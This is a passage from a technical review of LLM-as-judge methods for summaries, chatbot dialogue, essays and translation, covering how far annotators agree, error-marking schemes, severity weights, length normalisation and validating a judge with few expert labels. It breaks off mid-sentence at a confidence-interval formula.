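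Once the list of facts exists, GPT-4 agrees with people about which facts a summary contains almost as closely as people agree with one another. Agreement (alpha) was 0.65 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.66 among three human annotators. FineSurE's scores also changed less than G-Eval's when the researchers repeated the evaluation, with agreement on conciseness over three runs of 0.91 for FineSurE and 0.76 for G-Eval.

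A list of facts can't show whether a summary is coherent. Song, Su and colleagues left coherence out because they found its usual definition, the collective quality of all sentences, too unclear. Some ordering errors, such as swapped turns in a conversation, are specific enough to mark. A direct rating is simpler for an abrupt change of subject or a missing link. A judge can also mark errors first and then choose the rating, as OpeNLGauge does. OpeNLGauge's average correlation on SummEval was 0.53, about the same as G-Eval's 0.514.

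### Why SummEval can't settle the question

Both figures come from *SummEval*, so they share its weaknesses. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) built it from 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

The systems date from 2017 to 2019, and several copy whole sentences from the article. Copied sentences are nearly always faithful, so most consistency ratings are near the top of the scale. Twelve systems averaged at least 4.8, and only two averaged below 4. A judge can therefore get a good correlation for consistency by recognising the few systems with low ratings.

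A judge could agree well with consistency ratings without checking any facts. Fabbri and colleagues measured the typical length of the passages that each system copied from the source, and this length alone had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the systems' consistency ratings, higher than nearly all the evaluation metrics they tested. Current LLMs mostly rephrase, so a judge that rewards copying would be of little use on their summaries.

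Copying also did well on the other qualities. LEAD-3, which returns the first three sentences of the article, averaged 4.16 for coherence, almost the same as BART's 4.18. News articles put the main facts first, so the beginning makes a decent summary. The human-written reference summaries averaged only 3.26, partly because many were bullet points joined together and some contained links to other stories. A judge that learns from these ratings may not identify good summaries of meetings or medical records.

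The ratings are also noisy. In the first round, agreement between the experts was 0.41 (alpha). They then reviewed the summaries on which their scores differed by more than two points, this time seeing one another's scores, and agreement rose to 0.71. Some of that increase must come from correcting mistakes, but experts may also have moved towards their colleagues' opinions. They still disagreed most about coherence and relevance, the qualities for which a developer most needs a reliable standard.

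The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. The crowd workers also gave similar ratings for all four qualities, as if they were rating their overall impression each time. Mondshine and colleagues had the same problem when their annotators used these qualities, and suggest that people struggled to tell them apart. A judge whose "coherence" scores match such ratings may only be measuring general quality.

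High correlations are easier to achieve when the systems being compared vary widely in quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites earlier work in which metrics did worse when only the best systems were included. Developers now often choose between two strong LLMs, or two prompts for the same LLM, whose summaries are all fluent and mostly accurate. G-Eval's correlation of 0.514 comes from a collection that includes a GPT-2 model not fine-tuned for summarisation and systems that repeat themselves, so it doesn't show that a judge could tell which of two good summaries leaves out an important detail.

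## Evidence from dialogue and open-ended writing

A judge can check a translation or summary against its source, but most chatbot replies have no source. If someone writes "I had a terrible day at work", a chatbot could ask what happened, sympathise or suggest a walk, and any of these would be acceptable. To find a fault, the judge has to compare the reply with the earlier conversation, general knowledge and ordinary manners.

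Some faults spread over several turns. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) includes a German conversation in which a chatbot keeps telling an amateur astronomer that he has earned a shower and some sleep. Each remark is fine by itself, so it is hard to say which one the judge should mark as an error.

A reply can also be dull without containing a mistake. Kartáč and colleagues cover such cases by using "error" for any issue that affects the quality being evaluated. If that quality is how engaging a reply is, a judge can mark dullness as an error, though another reader may not find the reply dull.

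### Two annotators and one conversation

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her dog Max died last week and that she still takes their evening walk alone. The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. Walking is great exercise!" She writes that her sister wants her to get a puppy, but it feels too soon. The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. Does Max like other dogs?"

| Words in the replies | Annotator A | Annotator B |
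|---|---|---|
| "Walking is great exercise!" | Lacks empathy | No error |
| "I'm sorry to hear that", the second time | Repetition | No error |
| "Does Max like other dogs?" | Contradicts the user | Lacks empathy |

Both annotators are reasonable. B takes the remark about exercise as clumsy encouragement and thinks people often repeat their condolences. Both object to the question about Max, but A marks it because the chatbot forgot what the user said, and B marks it because it would hurt her. The F1 between them is 0.50 if any overlap counts as a match and zero if the labels also have to match.

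The question about Max is wrong only in light of the user's first message. If the chatbot had answered "That must be hard" both times, B would have had nothing to mark, even though few people would enjoy the conversation.

### Labelling each reply

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) avoids the problem of boundaries by labelling whole replies. Its method, ABC-Eval, has 16 labels, and annotators decide whether each one applies to each reply. Many labels describe faults, such as contradicting the user, ignoring the user, repeating itself or breaking common sense. Others describe good or neutral behaviour, such as showing empathy or changing the subject, which an error scheme would leave out. The labels have no severities. A chatbot's result for each label is the share of its replies given that label.

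Annotators worked on one small group of labels at a time. Before each group, they practised on three specially written conversations and saw explanations of their mistakes. Only those who got at most one or two replies wrong in the third conversation could continue.

Finch and colleagues tested the labels on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, and compared the labels with three other methods: rating each reply from 1 to 5, rating the whole conversation, and choosing the better of two conversations. Annotators agreed more closely on most of the labels than on most of the ratings or choices. The labels were also better overall at predicting how the students themselves judged the conversations.

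Labels could also detect smaller differences between chatbots. Among the six possible pairs of four chatbots, the self-contradiction label showed a significant difference in five. Each kind of consistency rating showed a significant difference in two pairs, and choosing the more consistent conversation did so in one. For relevance, however, ratings separated the chatbots at least as well as labels did.

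Applying the final set of labels took a median of 15 minutes per conversation, while rating the whole conversation took less than three. The researchers suggest that a simple rating may be the most efficient way to measure overall quality, and recommend the labels for finding specific weaknesses.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with severity weights. Failures of common sense were among the strongest predictors of how much students liked a conversation, but a chatbot's handling of facts predicted little. A scheme that gives every factual error 5 points might suit a medical chatbot, but it wouldn't measure what these students cared about.

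### ChatGPT's early results

In a follow-up, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could apply nine of the labels. They used GPT-3.5, now long out of date, on 1,634 replies, each labelled by two people. Each prompt covered one label for one reply and included the conversation so far.

The table shows ChatGPT's F1 and accuracy on eight of the faults. Accuracy is the share of all replies on which ChatGPT agreed with a person. The last column gives the accuracy a judge would have if it never marked a fault, calculated from how often people used each label.

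| Fault | F1 between people | F1 of ChatGPT | Accuracy of ChatGPT | Accuracy of never marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.68 | 0.41 | 90% | 93% |
| Ignores the user | 0.62 | 0.25 | 60% | 90% |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 89% | 92% |
| Breaks common sense | 0.56 | 0.35 | 78% | 80% |
| Irrelevant | 0.54 | 0.41 | 71% | 84% |
| Lacks empathy | 0.52 | 0.27 | 72% | 86% |
| Contradicts the user | 0.49 | 0.19 | 89% | 91% |
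| Contradicts itself | 0.44 | 0.21 | 83% | 94% |

ChatGPT did much worse than people on every fault. Its accuracy looks fairly good for several of them, but the judge that never marks a fault is more accurate on all eight. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for faults that occur in few replies.

The researchers read ChatGPT's reasoning in 40 disagreements with people for each label. About 14% of its mistakes came from forgetting something said earlier, 8% from mixing up the order of the conversation and 4% from confusing the speakers. In one case, a user mentioned a younger brother and the chatbot later asked which of them was older. ChatGPT labeled the question as not repetitive, reasoning that nobody had answered it yet. The researchers suggest comparing a reply with each earlier turn separately, much as a judge can check a summary against one key fact at a time.

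A later model also had difficulty naming the type of error. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, asked GPT-4o which error the last reply in a conversation contained. Depending on which error types they tested, it was right 25% to 49% of the time on ABC-Eval's conversations. On FEDI, another collection, it was right 11% to 19% of the time, compared with 10% to 13% for random guessing. They also point out that LLMs have trouble finding errors that their instructions don't mention, which matters when an updated chatbot starts making new kinds of mistakes.

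### Why 97% agreement can be weak

MEDAL tests newer judges in six languages. Mendonça and colleagues had LLMs play users in conversations with eight open-weight chatbots. GPT-4.1 labelled the conversations, and the researchers used its labels to choose 100 per language with a good mix of faults. Annotators trained in linguistics then decided whether each conversation contained any of eight faults and gave it an overall rating. Their labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show where a fault occurs.

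The next table gives the lowest and highest agreement between human annotators across English, Chinese, French and Portuguese. German and Spanish had only one annotator each.

| Fault | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 94–96% | 0.74–0.84 |
| Unsafe | 93–98% | 0.55–0.82 |
| Lacks common sense | 91–98% | 0.42–0.66 |
| Lacks empathy | 90–97% | 0.39–0.54 |
| Uninterpretable | 76–100% | 0.33–1.00 |
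| Incoherent | 68–95% | 0.24–0.59 |
| Irrelevant | 77–92% | 0.26–0.45 |
| Repetitive | 74–97% | 0.28–0.40 |

Average raw agreement across the four languages was above 95% for both factual errors and unsafe content. Alpha was also high for factual errors, which annotators could look up, but lower for unsafe content. For most other faults, raw agreement greatly overstates how well the annotators agreed.

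French repetition is the clearest case. The two annotators agreed on 97 of the 100 conversations, yet alpha was only 0.39. These figures imply that one conversation was marked as repetitive by both annotators, three by only one of them, and 96 by neither.

In English, raw agreement on repetition was only 76%. By the same calculation, both annotators marked repetition in nine conversations and only one did in another 24. This gives an F1 between annotators of 0.43, compared with 0.40 in French. The English annotators recognised repetition about as consistently as the French ones but had more possible cases to disagree about.

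### How newer judges compare with people

Mendonça and colleagues tested twelve judges, including o3 and GPT-5, on these conversations. The judges recognised conversations without a given fault about as well as people did, but people were significantly better than the best judge at finding faults on every label except "uninterpretable". The judges were closest to people on factual errors, repetition and uninterpretable replies, but even the top models had an F1 below 0.4 for lack of empathy and lack of common sense.

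OpenAI's models performed fairly evenly across the six languages, while DeepSeek-V3 did much worse in Spanish and French. Each language had 100 conversations and different annotators, so smaller differences between languages mean little.

GPT-4.1 helped choose the conversations, so the collection probably has too few of the faults that GPT-4.1 misses. The simulated users were also cooperative and rarely complained about a bad reply. Complaints from real users, such as "I just told you that", help the judge spot faults.

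Recent studies suggest that newer judges can do well when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an LLM judge decided whether a reply committed one violation specified in advance. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, close to the 0.76 between people. *NC-Bench* (2026) had judges name the type of conversational action in a reply, such as repeating or paraphrasing an earlier answer. Their kappas with one human annotator were 0.75 and 0.82, though on only 60 replies.

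Agreement between LLM judges and people was usually lower for broad ratings. In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa was 0.68 for whether an assistant had completed its task and 0.53 for five qualities of the dialogue. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), it was 0.70 for how natural a conversation sounded and 0.51 for whether the whole conversation was coherent. The coherence judge still matched people's rankings 84% of the time, so it may be good enough for comparing systems.

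LLM judges still have trouble with faults that depend on earlier turns. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if an assistant's memory stayed consistent during a conversation. One judge agreed with people in 83.8% of 80 cases, but its kappa was only 0.20, and the sample was too small to rule out a true kappa near zero.

Raw agreement can also be high because almost all the outputs are good. *ES-MemEval* (2026) reports 86.7% exact agreement between an LLM judge and people on one system's emotional support conversations, the same percentage as in *EUDAIMONIA*. But kappa was only 0.19, because people rated nearly all the conversations highly. *SPASM* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 as well as raw agreement for a rare fault, and this approach would also suit a test of a judge's error marks.

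In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.835 over 77,481 decisions about long conversations. This agreement is strong evidence that their judgments are reliable, but not that they are valid.

### Marking faults in articles, answers and stories

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had professional copy-editors mark faults such as irrelevant content, repetition and unsuitable tone in news articles and short answers to questions. "Slop" means low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. On articles, 64% to 80% of one editor's marks overlapped with another's. But the editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11.

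Texts with more marks were more likely to be judged "slop" (correlation 0.63). The editors seem to have agreed fairly well about where the problems were, but not about how bad those problems made the text. A fixed formula could turn their marks into consistent scores but would hide this disagreement.

GPT-5 was poor at finding the same passages as the editors. Given the editors' full guide, it had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.11, counted by characters. A small Qwen model trained on the task reached 0.32 and 0.30. This measure is stricter than the one used for overlap between editors, so the figures aren't directly comparable with that overlap.

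When GPT-5 looked for one kind of fault at a time, it was about as precise at deciding which articles had problems as choosing articles at random would have been. Its precision of 0.81 appeared to be a large improvement, but people had marked faults in 82% of the articles.

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, borrowed error marking from translation. Experts in seven fields compared Reddit users' answers with GPT-4's on 698 questions and marked about 1,800 errors. These included wrong facts, irrelevant content, missing information and unhelpful references or examples. The experts also marked false assumptions in the question, which a judge looking only at the answer would miss. Both kinds of answer were mostly accurate and relevant, but often incomplete.

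The experts also said which answer they preferred, and chose the one from GPT-4 81% of the time. Their agreement on these preferences (alpha) averaged only 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. Preferences therefore aren't necessarily more reliable than error marks as a standard for testing a judge.

Writing with fewer errors isn't always better. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three readers score 24 essays by LLMs and six by Korean students. The LLM essays averaged 18 points more out of 100, and every reader gave each one full marks for spelling. The student essays had the highest or joint-highest average on both measures of creativity and on natural phrasing, although readers agreed only weakly on these. The study is small, but an error count could easily miss these strengths.

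Stories contain some faults that a judge can mark. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) focuses on continuity errors, where a story contradicts something it has already established, such as a character's death. Spotting these errors often requires knowledge that the story doesn't state, such as how long a journey would take. A predictable plot or a lifeless character is harder to mark because no particular sentence is at fault.

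### Pairwise comparison and checklists

In pairwise comparison, a judge reads two texts and chooses the better one. This method doesn't require a definition of every fault, so it suits texts that can be good in different ways. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and LLMs grade legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys put answers of different levels in almost perfect order by comparing pairs. Their rubric scores (points given for each criterion on a list) barely recovered that order. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' rankings better with pairwise comparison than with the rubric. On US exams, however, a pairwise judge that used the rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric grading.

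*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) notes that pairwise judges are also prone to familiar biases, in which a text's position, its length or whether the judge wrote it affects the choice. Developers can reduce position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A preference also doesn't identify what they need to fix.

A checklist breaks a request into yes-or-no questions. If the request is for a 250-word recommendation letter, one question would be "Is the letter about 250 words long?" *AutoChecklist* (2026) argues that such questions avoid the order bias of pairwise comparison and are less subjective than ratings. Checklists also let a judge check whether something required is missing, which error marking does badly.

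Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested checklists on answers to instructions, using 48 combinations of eight judges and six ways of writing the checklist questions. Each judge first evaluated the answers ten times without a checklist, then used one only where its verdicts varied. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations in pairwise comparison, but in none of them in direct scoring.

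Furuhashi and colleagues examined questions that had lowered agreement with human ratings and found more than 85% of them usable. Many matched questions that people had written for the same tasks. The researchers suspect that the human ratings were partly responsible for the lower agreement, since raters may apply unclear or inconsistent criteria.

No published study seems to have used one current LLM to compare error marking with direct scoring, pairwise comparison and checklists on the same stories, instructions or long answers. OpeNLGauge's results on TopicalChat and TIGERScore's results on stories compare judges that differ in both model and training. ABC-Eval and MEDAL have neither error spans nor severities, so they can't test a judge that calculates an MQM score for a conversation.

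### Whether to count errors at all

Critics of error counts can point to the Korean essays and to the copy-editors who marked similar passages but reached different verdicts. Error counts also favor cautious responses, because a chatbot that answers everything with "Tell me more" will rarely state a wrong fact or contradict itself.

The best evidence for separate labels comes from ABC-Eval, where they predicted conversation quality better than ratings or comparisons did. *EUDAIMONIA* also reports that people and a recent LLM can agree well on narrow violations. But ABC-Eval counted good behaviour as well as mistakes, and its chatbots made many mistakes, breaking common sense in about 15% to 20% of their replies. In MEDAL, GPT-4.1 found five of the eight faults in fewer than 5% of conversations in every language except German, even though the chatbots were small and medium-sized open models.

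Good chatbots are hard to tell apart by their faults because those faults are rare. If one chatbot contradicts itself in 20% of conversations and another in 30%, a standard statistical test needs about 290 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 2% and 3%, the test needs about 3,800 with each, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Error labels therefore seem better for monitoring particular faults than for measuring overall quality. A developer of a library chatbot could track how often it gives the wrong opening hours or forgets what a user has said, and report each rate separately. To find out which of two versions people prefer, she could ask them to compare conversations.

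## Turning marked errors into a score

The way a developer turns marked errors into a score can change which of two texts ranks higher. Suppose a judge marks one major error in a 50-word summary of a council report and six minor errors in a 200-word summary of the same report. With the usual weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the short summary has 5 penalty points and the long one has 6, so the short one ranks higher. Scoring per 100 words reverses the ranking, because the short summary then has 10 points and the long one has 3.

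The total and the rate are both valid scores. The total measures how many errors a reader will meet in the whole text, while the rate measures how often the system makes them. The developer can also let the judge choose a score after marking the errors, or work out the weights from human ratings.

### Adding up the penalties

The simplest formula is the one WMT uses for MQM:

score = −(5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors)

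The short summary gets −5 and the long one −6. Longer texts have more room for errors, so they tend to score worse. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a segment with two major errors lowers the score from −10 to −20, though the quality hasn't changed. Freitag and colleagues limited annotators to five errors per segment partly for this reason. With that limit, the long summary would also get −5.

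*xCOMET* (2023) caps the total penalty at 25 and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (25 − penalty) ÷ 25

This gives 0.80 for the short summary and 0.76 for the long one. The scale is easier to read, but the order is the same.

TIGERScore also adds up penalties, of at most 5 points per error. Jiang and colleagues warn that the sum can differ from a judgement of the whole text. Long outputs often contain several errors, while a judge may mark the whole of a short output as one error. A worthless short answer could lose 5 points while a good long answer with six 1-point errors loses 6. They leave a better way of combining errors to future research.

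### Dividing by length

*LQM* (2026), an error scheme for translation, divides the penalty by the number of words:

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − penalty ÷ words))

The short summary now gets 90 and the long one 97. PolyTope, the scheme for news summaries, uses the same kind of formula.

Dividing total penalties by summary length changes the ranking of the ten summarisers in Huang and colleagues' PolyTope results. LEAD-3 moves from sixth to fourth and TextRank from ninth to seventh. Both systems copy whole sentences and write about 65 words per summary, while one of the systems they overtake writes about 46. The top three places and the last don't change.

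The developer has to choose which text's length to divide the error sum by. *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022) describes a translation company that counts errors per thousand words of the source. That works for translation, where a longer source means a longer translation. But two summaries of one report share the same source, so dividing by its length doesn't change how they rank.

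Dividing by the summary's own length also rewards padding. If the short summary gains 50 words of trivia and the judge marks the trivia as one minor error, the summary's penalty rises from 5 to 6, but its rate falls from 10 to 6 penalty points per 100 words. Any addition with fewer penalty points per word than the rest of the text improves the score.

Rates are also unstable for short texts. If a second annotator calls the short summary's error minor, its rate drops from 10 to 2, which is better than the long summary's 3. In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) argue that samples below about 250 words are too small for an ordinary quality score, because people disagree so much about individual errors. They recommend a proportional score for medium samples and a non-linear one above about 5,000 words. These limits come from translation,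 but small samples are also a problem for summaries.

A developer can get a larger sample by combining many summaries from one system. If one system had written both example summaries, averaging their rates would give 6.5 points per 100 words, while pooling them (dividing the 11 total points by the 250 total words) would give 4.4. Averaging gives each summary equal weight regardless of length, so a single error in a very short summary can dominate the result. Pooling prevents this by weighting each word equally.

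Dividing error counts by length doesn't always bring scores closer to human opinion. In Kocmi and colleagues' study of translation, the number of major errors in a segment correlated at −0.52 with the annotator's own score, but dividing by segment length weakened the correlation to −0.37. One serious error may lower a reader's opinion about as much in a fairly long passage as in a short one.

### When one missing fact ruins a summary

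Suppose a third summary has 200 accurate words about the vote, the roof and the petition, but never mentions that the library will close. The judge marks one major omission, which gives the summary a penalty of 5, the same as the short summary. Its rate of 2.5 points per 100 words is the best of the three, even though this summary is probably the least useful to residents.

A critical severity level can correct this if its weight is high enough:

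| How the scheme treats the missing closure | Short summary | Long summary | Summary without the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (5), total penalty | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Major (5), per 100 words | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Critical (10), per 100 words | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical (25), per 100 words | 10 | 3 | 12.5 |

PolyTope gives critical errors a weight of 10, which still leaves the third summary ahead of the short one per 100 words. *LQM*'s weight of 25 puts it last. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) goes further, with 100 points for errors that make a translation unusable and may cause harm. It multiplies the severity by a weight for the error's category:

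error score = category weight × severity

A developer could use the category weight to make omissions count more in a newsletter and wrong doses count more in medical notes.

Another solution is to fail any text that has a critical error, whatever its total score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which tests translations of the ancient physician Galen, includes this rule. It suits deciding whether to publish a text, but it's less useful for comparing weak systems, because it doesn't distinguish a text with one critical error from a text with five.

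*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* describes the Pyramid method, which weights each fact by the number of human reference summaries that mention it. If four references mention the closure, two mention the cost of the roof and one mentions the petition, a summary that omits only the closure earns 3 of the 7 points. This method needs several references for each source. A developer without them can set the weights when listing the key facts. All of these formulas depend on the judge noticing the omission, which LLM judges often fail to do.

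### Letting the judge choose the score

In ESA, the annotator or judge chooses the score after marking the errors:

score = judgement(source, text, marked errors)

*Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) uses a prompt of this kind. The LLM lists each error with an explanation and a severity, then chooses a score from 0 to 100 using descriptions much like ESA's. For the summaries above, it could give the long one 85, the short one 60 and the one without the closure 20.

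A judge that chooses the score can also avoid counting one mistake twice. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, the English "entered" means "went in", but the German translation uses the verb for typing something in. The annotator had to mark both the main verb and the auxiliary verb, because correcting one means changing the other. A formula would deduct points for each mark, but the annotator gave the sentence a single score of 70.

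Kocmi and colleagues also compared the scores annotators gave with scores calculated from the errors they had marked. The annotators' own scores agreed better with the earlier MQM campaign, with Kendall correlations of 0.227 versus 0.170 for one team and 0.250 versus 0.236 for the other. This gives some support to choosing a score after marking errors, although the advantage was small for the second team and the annotators were people, not LLMs.

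The drawback is that if the developer later decides a missing petition is a minor error, she has to run the judge again to get new holistic scores, whereas with a formula she only has to change a weight. A metric can also use both methods, as *xCOMET* does by combining a score calculated from its marked errors with scores it predicts directly.

### Judging long texts one sentence at a time

All of these methods assume that the judge finds errors equally well in short and long texts. Domhan and Zhu tested this on WMT's 2024 translations in three language pairs. They gave six LLMs the same translations as segments (averaging 103 tokens, source and translation together), as whole documents (507 tokens) and as groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

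The judges marked fewer errors when they received more text at once. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated whole documents, its answers averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 1,000 in total when it annotated each document's segments separately. The researchers suspect that models rarely encounter answers that long. In a collection of ordinary chats, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens.

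To fix this, they showed the judge the full source and translation but had it mark errors in only one sentence at a time. The table compares this method with an ordinary prompt for two of the models. The error counts are estimates from multiplying each model's running time by the number of errors it marked per second.

| Judge and method | Correct system rankings, one document | Correct system rankings, five documents | Errors marked, one document | Errors marked, five documents |
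|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, all at once | 82.0% | 72.6% | 73,000 | 37,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one sentence at a time | 85.0% | 86.6% | 148,000 | 142,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all at once | 72.1% | 72.6% | 64,000 | 23,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one sentence at a time | 80.6% | 82.3% | 120,000 | 116,000 |

When DeepSeek-V3 read five documents at once with the ordinary prompt, it marked about half as many errors in the same translations, and its ranking accuracy fell by more than nine points. Qwen2.5-32B lost nearly two-thirds of its marks, but its ranking accuracy, already low, didn't fall, so checking ranking accuracy alone can miss a large loss of error marks. Judging one sentence at a time kept the number of marks almost constant and improved both models' ranking accuracy. On long inputs, it also brought the marks closer to human ones.

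Other fixes had mixed results. Giving the judge worked examples of matching length barely helped. Asking it for an overall score after it marked the errors didn't help by itself, but worked well when the judge handled one sentence at a time. Training GPT-4o on about 43,000 human-annotated texts of different lengths also kept its results stable.

Judging sentence by sentence takes longer. For groups of five documents, DeepSeek-V3 needed 156 minutes instead of 46. The method also can't detect a sentence missing from the translation, because the judge has nothing to examine.

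### Why length matters more for summaries and conversations

Dividing penalty points by length can favour systems that write more, because the judge may miss a larger share of the errors in longer texts. Translations of one document all have roughly the same length, so missed errors affect competing systems in a similar way. Summarisers and chatbots, however, can differ greatly in how much they write. Suppose two systems both make errors worth 3 penalty points per 100 words. If the judge finds every error in the first system's 100-word summaries but only half of the errors in the second system's 1,000-word summaries, it reports rates of 3 and 1.5, and the second system looks twice as good.

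Judges can also be too harsh on long texts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, joined up to five segments of professionally corrected translations, which they treated as error-free. All six metrics they tested gave the longer passages lower scores in all ten language pairs. With an error-marking prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell by 1.8 to 8.6 points out of 100, depending on the language, and Qwen3-8B's by 5.4 to 13.5. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale.

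This fits Domhan and Zhu's finding. Suppose a judge raises one false alarm in each of five segments when it reads them separately, but only two in total when it reads them together. The joined text then has two marks, which is more than any one segment has but fewer than the five they have in total. Adding up penalties makes the longer text score worse because of the false alarms, while dividing by length makes it score better because of the errors the judge missed.

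Longer wording alone doesn't always lower the score. Zhang and colleagues also compared 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professionals had rated equal. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored the longer version higher about as often as the shorter one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the longer version higher in about 59% of cases, counting ties as half. A length correction that suits one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

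For a long summary, the developer can show the judge the whole source but have it check one summary sentence at a time, then look for missing facts separately. For a conversation, the judge can check each reply alongside everything before it, so it can still detect when a chatbot forgets what the user said. Domhan and Zhu tested only translation, so the benefit for summaries and conversations is plausible but unproven. The judge also has to reread the source or the earlier conversation for each sentence or reply it checks.

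### Fitting the weights to human ratings

If people have rated some of the texts, the developer can calculate weights from those ratings:

predicted rating = a − b × major errors − c × minor errors

Here *a* is the expected rating of a text with no marked errors, and *b* and *c* are the points deducted for each kind of error. A standard regression finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the ratings.

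Suppose readers give a flawless summary 100, the short summary 60 and the long one 88. The major error then lowers the score by 40 points and each minor error lowers it by 2, a ratio of 20 to 1. With these weights, the long summary scores higher without any division by length. Readers who prefer the long summary may therefore be penalizing major errors more heavily than the usual weights do, rather than judging errors in relation to length. A real analysis would need many more summaries, and the developer could add length to the formula to see whether it improves the predictions.

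An evaluator who will use an LLM judge to produce the scores should fit the error weights by regression on that judge's marks. If the judge often marks correct phrases as minor errors, the regression will probably give minor errors a lower weight than it would with careful human marks.

Kocmi and colleagues tried different error weights for translation to see which produced scores closest to those ESA annotators gave. With a minor error counted as 1, the best weight for a major error was 4.8, close to the usual 5. But the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, and the study covered only English to German.

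### Whether translation weights work elsewhere

No published study seems to have tested whether the weights of 1 and 5 predict human ratings of summaries, dialogue, stories or descriptions of data. Huang and colleagues applied weights of 1, 5 and 10 to summaries, but they set these in advance instead of fitting them to ratings. TIGERScore's correlations with human ratings aren't evidence about fixed weights either, because its judge chooses a penalty for each error.

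Weights vary even within translation. The company that counts errors per thousand words gives a major error only twice the weight of a minor one. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes a judge that grades each error from 1 to 4 and adds up the grades, so the worst error counts as much as four of the mildest errors. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compares sets of weights on translations of emotional user posts and finds that weights of 1, 5 and 10 give the most stable rankings. But stable rankings don't show that the weights match readers' opinions.

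Students in the ABC-Eval study minded some kinds of fault far more than others, which is another reason to doubt that one weight would suit every major error in a conversation.

Without ratings, a developer can at least check whether her conclusion depends on the weights. In the opening example, the short summary has a lower total penalty than the long one when a major error counts for less than 6, and a higher total when it counts for more. The long summary has the lower penalty per 100 words at any weight above 1.5. Changing the weight from 5 to 10 therefore reverses the ranking by total penalty but not the ranking by penalty per 100 words.

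## Checking a transferred judge with few labels

Suppose the developer has a judge for her newsletter summaries and can pay for about 40 hours of expert time. With those hours, she can find out roughly how many of the judge's marks are right, how many errors it misses, and whether it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. Building a test collection like WMT's would take more time.

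### A procedure for a small budget

She takes 60 summaries at random from the systems she wants to evaluate, leaving out any that she used to write the prompt. Then she runs six checks:

| Check | What she learns | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts separately mark and score the 60 summaries | Whether people apply the scheme consistently | Reliability of the labels |
| The judge annotates the same summaries twice | Whether its marks and scores are stable | Reliability of the judge |
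| She compares the judge with each expert | Whether it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other | Validity, if the experts' labels are sound |
| Two experts rule on 100 of the judge's marks without knowing who made them | How many of its marks are correct | Validity |
| The judge annotates summaries that she believes are correct | How often it raises false alarms | Validity |
| She plants about 100 known errors | How many errors it misses, and of which types | Validity |

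If an expert needs ten minutes to mark the errors in a summary, two to decide whether a marked error is real and one to check a planted error, the check takes about 38 hours. Summaries in which no expert marked an error can serve as the correct ones.

The evaluator should freeze the prompt, error scheme and matching rule before seeing any results. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, did this for a score that estimates whether answers from a database are correct. They froze the code and thresholds before testing on a second set of questions, so they couldn't adjust either to suit the results.

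As in translation, the matching rule also affects measured agreement between human annotators. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compared the unsupported passages that individual annotators marked in LLM outputs with those marked by the majority of their colleagues. The average F1 was 0.29 when boundaries had to be identical and 0.65 when the score was based on shared characters.

If the experts disagree badly, she should improve the scheme before testing the judge, since nobody can tell which expert it should match. If the judge's verdicts on the same text vary between runs, she can average several runs. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes another reliability test, which adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation to a text. The judge's verdict shouldn't change, because the words are the same.

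For the blind rulings, she should mix the judge's marks with the experts', put them all in the same format and remove the explanations, whose style could reveal the source. No expert should rule on their own marks. She needs the experts' marks for comparison because checkers may reject human marks too. In the blind check by Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, they rejected more than half of the crowdworkers' marks.

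### How much a small sample can show

If the experts accept 50 of the judge's 100 marks, the best estimate of its precision is 50%. The usual 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n is:

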